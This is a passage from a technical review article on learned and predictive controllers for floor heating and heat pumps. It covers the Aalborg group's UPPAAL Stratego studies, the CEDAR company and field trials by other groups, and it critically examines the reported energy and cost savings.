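In 2016 the Aalborg group also connected UPPAAL Stratego to hardware that Seluxit sells. Agesen and colleagues built a demonstrator with a real gateway, relay box and valves, but the house was still simulated.

### The demonstrator

A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, runs the simulated house and HomePort, a program that gives devices from different manufacturers a common web interface. UPPAAL Stratego runs on a separate server. Every 15 minutes of simulated time, it reads the temperatures and the weather forecast through HomePort and sends back new valve settings. The real valves open and close together with the simulated ones. A floor warms up too slowly for a good demonstration, so the simulation runs 60 times faster than real time. To control a real house, the same set-up would read the temperatures from Seluxit's sensors instead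 of the simulation.

Each strategy is valid for a limited period. If no new strategy arrives before that period ends, a bang-bang controller takes over. If the connection to the server broke, the heating would keep working, but with simpler control.

The group tested the controller on three days of winter weather from each of five cities. Forecasts came from the web service Weather Underground, which can also supply them live. The simulation applied the recorded temperatures to the house, so forecast errors could worsen the controller's results.

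| Weather | Distance, bang-bang | Distance, learned | Reduction in distance | Reduction with wrong coefficients | Hot water saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aalborg | 14,583 | 8,342 | 43% | 41% | 10% |
| Anadyr | 2,385,515 | 1,483,272 | 37% | 36% | 2% |
| Ankara | 17,985 | 10,464 | 41% | 41% | 10% |
| Minneapolis | 22,052 | 12,175 | 44% | 42% | 12% |
| Murmansk | 399,421 | 187,941 | 52% | 52% | 6% |

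Agesen and colleagues describe these reductions as an increase in "user satisfaction", but the term refers to the distance, and they did not survey any users. The distance also makes the improvement look larger than it would feel, because it adds up the squared gaps between actual and target temperature. A 43% reduction in the distance means the typical gap shrinks by only about a quarter.

In Anadyr, in the far east of Russia, the house was too cold under either controller. The bang-bang controller used 23,040 units of hot water, exactly 80 for each of the 288 periods, which suggests that the heating ran at full output throughout. The learned controller used almost as much, so its lower distance must have come mainly from better choices about which rooms received the water.

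To test robustness, the group randomly changed the coefficients for heat exchange, heat loss and heating in the controller's model by up to 20%. The results, shown in the fifth column of the table, were nearly the same. This is encouraging, because nobody knows these coefficients exactly for a real house. But random errors partly cancel out, which would not happen if the model underestimated the heat loss of every room. The test also did not vary the simplified form of the equations.

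According to the abstract of *Comfort and Energy Optimization for Floor Heating Systems*, the group was installing its method in a real house in Aalborg at the time. Neither the abstract nor the group's 2022 and 2025 heat-pump papers, which build on the same method, report measurements from that house.

### Heat pumps and models estimated from data

The group's later work moved from the valves to the heat pump that warms the water. In *End-to-End Heat-Pump Control Using Continuous Time Stochastic Modelling and Uppaal Stratego* (2022), Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues studied a four-room, 150 m² house. Each room keeps an ordinary bang-bang thermostat, and the learned controller sets only the heat pump's intensity, from 0 to 10.

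This changes the problem in two ways. The controller has 11 options per period instead of 2,048, so it can look much further ahead. And since the price of electricity varies from hour to hour, it can save money by heating the floor when electricity is cheap. The controller minimizes

F = ∫ [(1 − W) · cost(t) + W · √(Σ_i (T^g − T_i(t))²)] dt,

where cost(t) is the price of electricity multiplied by the power the heat pump uses, and W is the weight on comfort, between 0 and 1. A scaling factor, calculated from the week before the test, makes the cost and comfort terms comparable in size.

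A controller that stores heat in the floor needs a model of the floor. The 2016 equation had one temperature per room, but the new model has three, for the room air (T_r), the floor (T_h) and the surrounding walls (T_e).

dT_r/dt = α_h (T_h − T_r) + α_e (T_e − T_r) + α_s S

dT_h/dt = (α_h/β_h)(T_r − T_h) + α_w M (T_f − T_h)

dT_e/dt = (α_e/β_e)(T_r − T_e) + α_a (T_a − T_e) + Σ_n α_n (T_n − T_e)

The air exchanges heat with the floor and the walls and gains some from the sun, S. The floor gains heat from hot water with temperature T_f and flow rate M. The walls exchange heat with the outside air, at temperature T_a, and with the other rooms, at T_n. Because the floor now has its own temperature, it keeps heating the room after M drops to zero, for hours if its heat capacity β_h is large.

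This is a grey-box model, meaning that its equations come from physics and its coefficients from data. The program CTSM-R, from the Technical University of Denmark, searches for the coefficients that best fit the recorded temperatures. It fits one room at a time and took less than seven minutes per room, using five days of data. However, the data were also simulated, using a very detailed model of an experimental house, built in a project called OpSys.

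The estimated model usually predicted the room temperatures to within half a degree. The main exception was the living room, which includes the kitchen. The predictions there were wrong whenever the simulated residents cooked, because the model's equations have no term for heat from the stove.

No sensor measures the floor or wall temperatures, so the controller has to estimate them. It does this by simulating the next 15 minutes from its previous estimates and the heat pump setting it has just chosen. In the tests, the estimates stayed within 0.1 °C of the correct values. Estimating them accurately would be harder in a real house, because the model that produces the estimates would be partly wrong.

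### A longer horizon and the savings

The controller plans 12 hours ahead, or 48 15-minute periods, compared with 45 minutes in the 2016 tests. A much longer horizon would add little, because electricity prices are available only a day in advance and weather forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. Twelve hours is long enough to warm a floor at night for the following morning.

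The number of possible sequences of settings over 12 hours still has 50 digits. But Hasrat and colleagues used the newer Q-learning method, and the tool can try each of the 11 settings about 50 times in any one period over 600 simulated runs.

Learning a strategy takes up to 15 minutes on a single processor core. The controller then uses the strategy for six hours, looking up a new setting every 15 minutes from the latest temperatures and forecast. One core could therefore serve about 24 houses in turn.

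Hasrat and colleagues simulated a week with weather from February 2018 and compared the learned controller with a bang-bang controller, which ran the heat pump either at full power or not at all. With a weight of 0.4 on comfort, the learned controller cut the cost of heating by 33% with about the same comfort. With a weight of 0.5, it cut the cost by 30% and discomfort by 15%.

The journal version, *A toolchain for domestic heat-pump control using Uppaal Stratego* (Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), added three more weeks from different months and reported savings of up to 39% at comparable comfort. Savings reached 46 to 49% when the residents accepted any temperature within a one-degree band, or a lower temperature while they were asleep or out. The learned controller still saved 33% with an old heat pump that could only be on or off, which suggests that most of the saving comes from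 choosing when to heat rather than at what power.

The weakness of these results is that the estimated model also served as the test house. The detailed OpSys model would have represented a real house better, but it needed too much computation and its software licence made many parallel runs impractical. The researchers made the test harder by giving the controller imperfect forecasts, hiding the floor and wall temperatures and delaying its response by 15 minutes, but the controller still had the correct equations and coefficients. The test did not include, for example, the cooking that had upset the predictions for the living room.

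### Six occupied apartments

In *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building* (2025), Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues used data from an occupied three-storey apartment block in northern Denmark, built around 1950 and renovated in 2012–13. The study covers one staircase with six apartments, which share a 10-kilowatt heat pump and a 200-litre hot-water tank. Sensors recorded temperatures, water flow and heat use every five minutes from January 2022 to January 2023.

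To keep the problem manageable, the researchers treated each apartment as a single room with an average temperature and target. Estimating the coefficients from three weeks of data in March 2022 took about ten minutes per apartment. Over those same three weeks, the model's average error was 0.3 °C. It missed nearly half of the highest temperatures, which usually occurred between 15:00 and 18:00 on warm, sunny days. With only one temperature per apartment, the model cannot represent the sun shining into a particular room.

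The coefficients also became less accurate over time. The researchers tested the March model on the rest of the year and found the first week in which its average error exceeded 1 °C. This happened in mid-April for apartment 5, six weeks after the start, and a week later for apartment 6. For the other four apartments it happened in June or later, and for apartment 1 not until the following February. Hasrat and colleagues therefore recommend re-estimating the coefficients every six weeks. They suggest that the errors come from the changing seasons, residents who open windows or change their target temperatures, and the simplicity of the model, and they doubt that ageing materials are to blame.

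The controller chooses among ten heat pump levels and three ways of mixing hot water from the tank with cooler water returning from the apartments. It learns a new strategy every 90 minutes, again with a 12-hour horizon. Learning one every 15 minutes took six times as much computation and improved the results only marginally.

The comparison was also tougher than before. Besides a bang-bang controller, it included the building's existing one, which sets the water temperature according to the weather: 40 °C when it is −12 °C outside, for example, and 38 °C when it is 7 °C. The researchers simulated one week with the weather and electricity prices of January 2023:

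| Controller | Energy used by the heat pump | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 511.8 kWh | 224.2 kroner |
| Existing weather-based controller | 487.5 kWh | 217.5 kroner |
| Learned controller | 335.5 kWh | 124.0 kroner |

The learned controller used 31% less energy than the existing one, and its electricity cost 43% less, with about the same comfort. Cost fell more than energy use because more of the electricity was used in cheap hours, which lowered the average price per kilowatt-hour by 17%. These figures are for a weight of 0.6 on comfort. The printed formula attaches this weight to cost, but the text and results treat it as the weight on comfort. With a weight of 0.1, the cost fell by more than 90%, but discomfort rose to about two and a half times that of the bang-bang controller.

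The study used real sensor data but simulated the control, so the learned controller never ran the building's heat pump. As in the earlier studies, the simulated building used the same estimated equations as the controller.

A 31% drop in energy use also needs explaining, because an apartment kept equally warm loses about as much heat as before. Part of the explanation may be that the estimated coefficient for how strongly hot water warms the floor is practically zero for apartments 3 and 5 in the values from March 2022. In a model with these values, sending less hot water to those apartments saves energy without making them noticeably colder. The two apartments account for about 45% of the reduction in the six apartments' energy use. If the January simulation used the same values, much of the two apartments' saving would not occur in the real building.

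### CEDAR

Co-author Peter Gjøl Jensen founded the company CEDAR in 2024 to sell this kind of control. According to Hasrat and colleagues, CEDAR has installed an enhanced version of the system in several real homes. It runs on a small computer similar to a Raspberry Pi 4, which draws at most 4 watts. The set-up costs about 2,200 kroner (€300), and sensors add about 1,000 kroner (€134).

The company projects that a moderately modern household would save 2,000 to 5,000 kroner a year, which would pay back the initial cost within one to two years. That calculation leaves out any running fee, although *CEDAR* (Andersen, 2024), a profile from Aalborg University's technology transfer office, describes the product as subscription-based.

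The same profile mentions "preliminary results" with cost savings of up to 50%. That figure may well come from simulation. *CEDAR*, a project sheet from Annex 56 of the international Heat Pumping Technologies programme, reports savings of 30 to 40% in virtual houses, and another 11 percentage points if residents accept more flexible temperatures. It lists validating these results among the project's aims.

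In *Hot idea*, written for the university, Witten (2025) reports that homes and businesses were using the product by November 2025. Witten writes that it can roughly halve the cost of running a heat pump "under ideal conditions", but gives no measurements. Neither the company nor anyone independent appears to have published figures on customers' savings.

Jensen told Witten that good technology had not been enough to reach customers. The founders had expected to sell software to heat pump manufacturers, but built a complete platform that also monitors the system and collects data. Service technicians, for instance, want a warning before a heat pump breaks down.

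### Field trials by other groups

Other researchers have tested predictive and learned controllers in occupied homes. *Long-term experimental study of price responsive predictive control* (Thorsteinsson, Kalaee and colleagues, 2023) describes how a different group at Aalborg University ran a predictive controller for four months in a Danish family house with a heat pump. Trials with reinforcement learning have been much shorter. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues could find only four earlier ones in residential buildings, with a combined length of 43 days.

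Mulayim and colleagues also tested the learned controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana, and compared it with a conventional model predictive controller that ran in the same house for another month. The learned controller used 22% less energy than the house's existing controller, and the conventional one used 20% less. But the learned controller caused somewhat more discomfort, and the conventional one performed better when the researchers considered both energy and comfort. The learned controller's advantage was that it built its model of the house automatically from past data, while engineers had to build the conventional controller's model by hand.

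The method the researchers had planned to use for the learned controller was unworkable in the house, so they had to modify it substantially. They also struggled to give the controller a safe starting point and to keep it learning properly while its decisions affected the occupants.

The controller also could not operate the heat pump directly. It chose how much electrical power to use, and the system then had to translate this into a thermostat setting. If the setting rose too sharply, an inefficient electric backup heater would switch on. In the Aalborg simulations, the heat pump runs at whatever level the controller selects. An existing heat pump may not allow this, so a retrofitted controller could face the same problem as the Indiana controller.

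Ordinary communication failures matter too. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of controllers in a commercial building, where failures often came from errors in the connection between programs rather than from the control methods. The 2016 demonstrator falls back to bang-bang control when a strategy arrives late, but this fallback would not detect a valve that ignores its command.

Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to the original floor heating problem, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*. Their controller sets both the floor heating valves and the temperature of the water from the heat pump. They trained a neural network in a detailed simulation of a particular home, then installed it in that home for part of a heating season without further training.

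This is close to the approach that the Aalborg group rejected in 2016, when its tool could not learn a complete strategy in advance. A neural network can generalise across many more states, and once trained it needs very little computation to make a decision. But a network trained in advance cannot adapt if the simulation is wrong or the house changes, unless someone retrains it. The Aalborg method can use new coefficients the next time it learns a strategy.

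Manjavacas and colleagues report that their controller kept the home within its comfort limits while adjusting the valves and water temperature. This is evidence that a controller trained entirely in simulation can run real floor heating. This result doesn't show whether the controller saves energy, because a simple thermostat can also keep a home within those limits.
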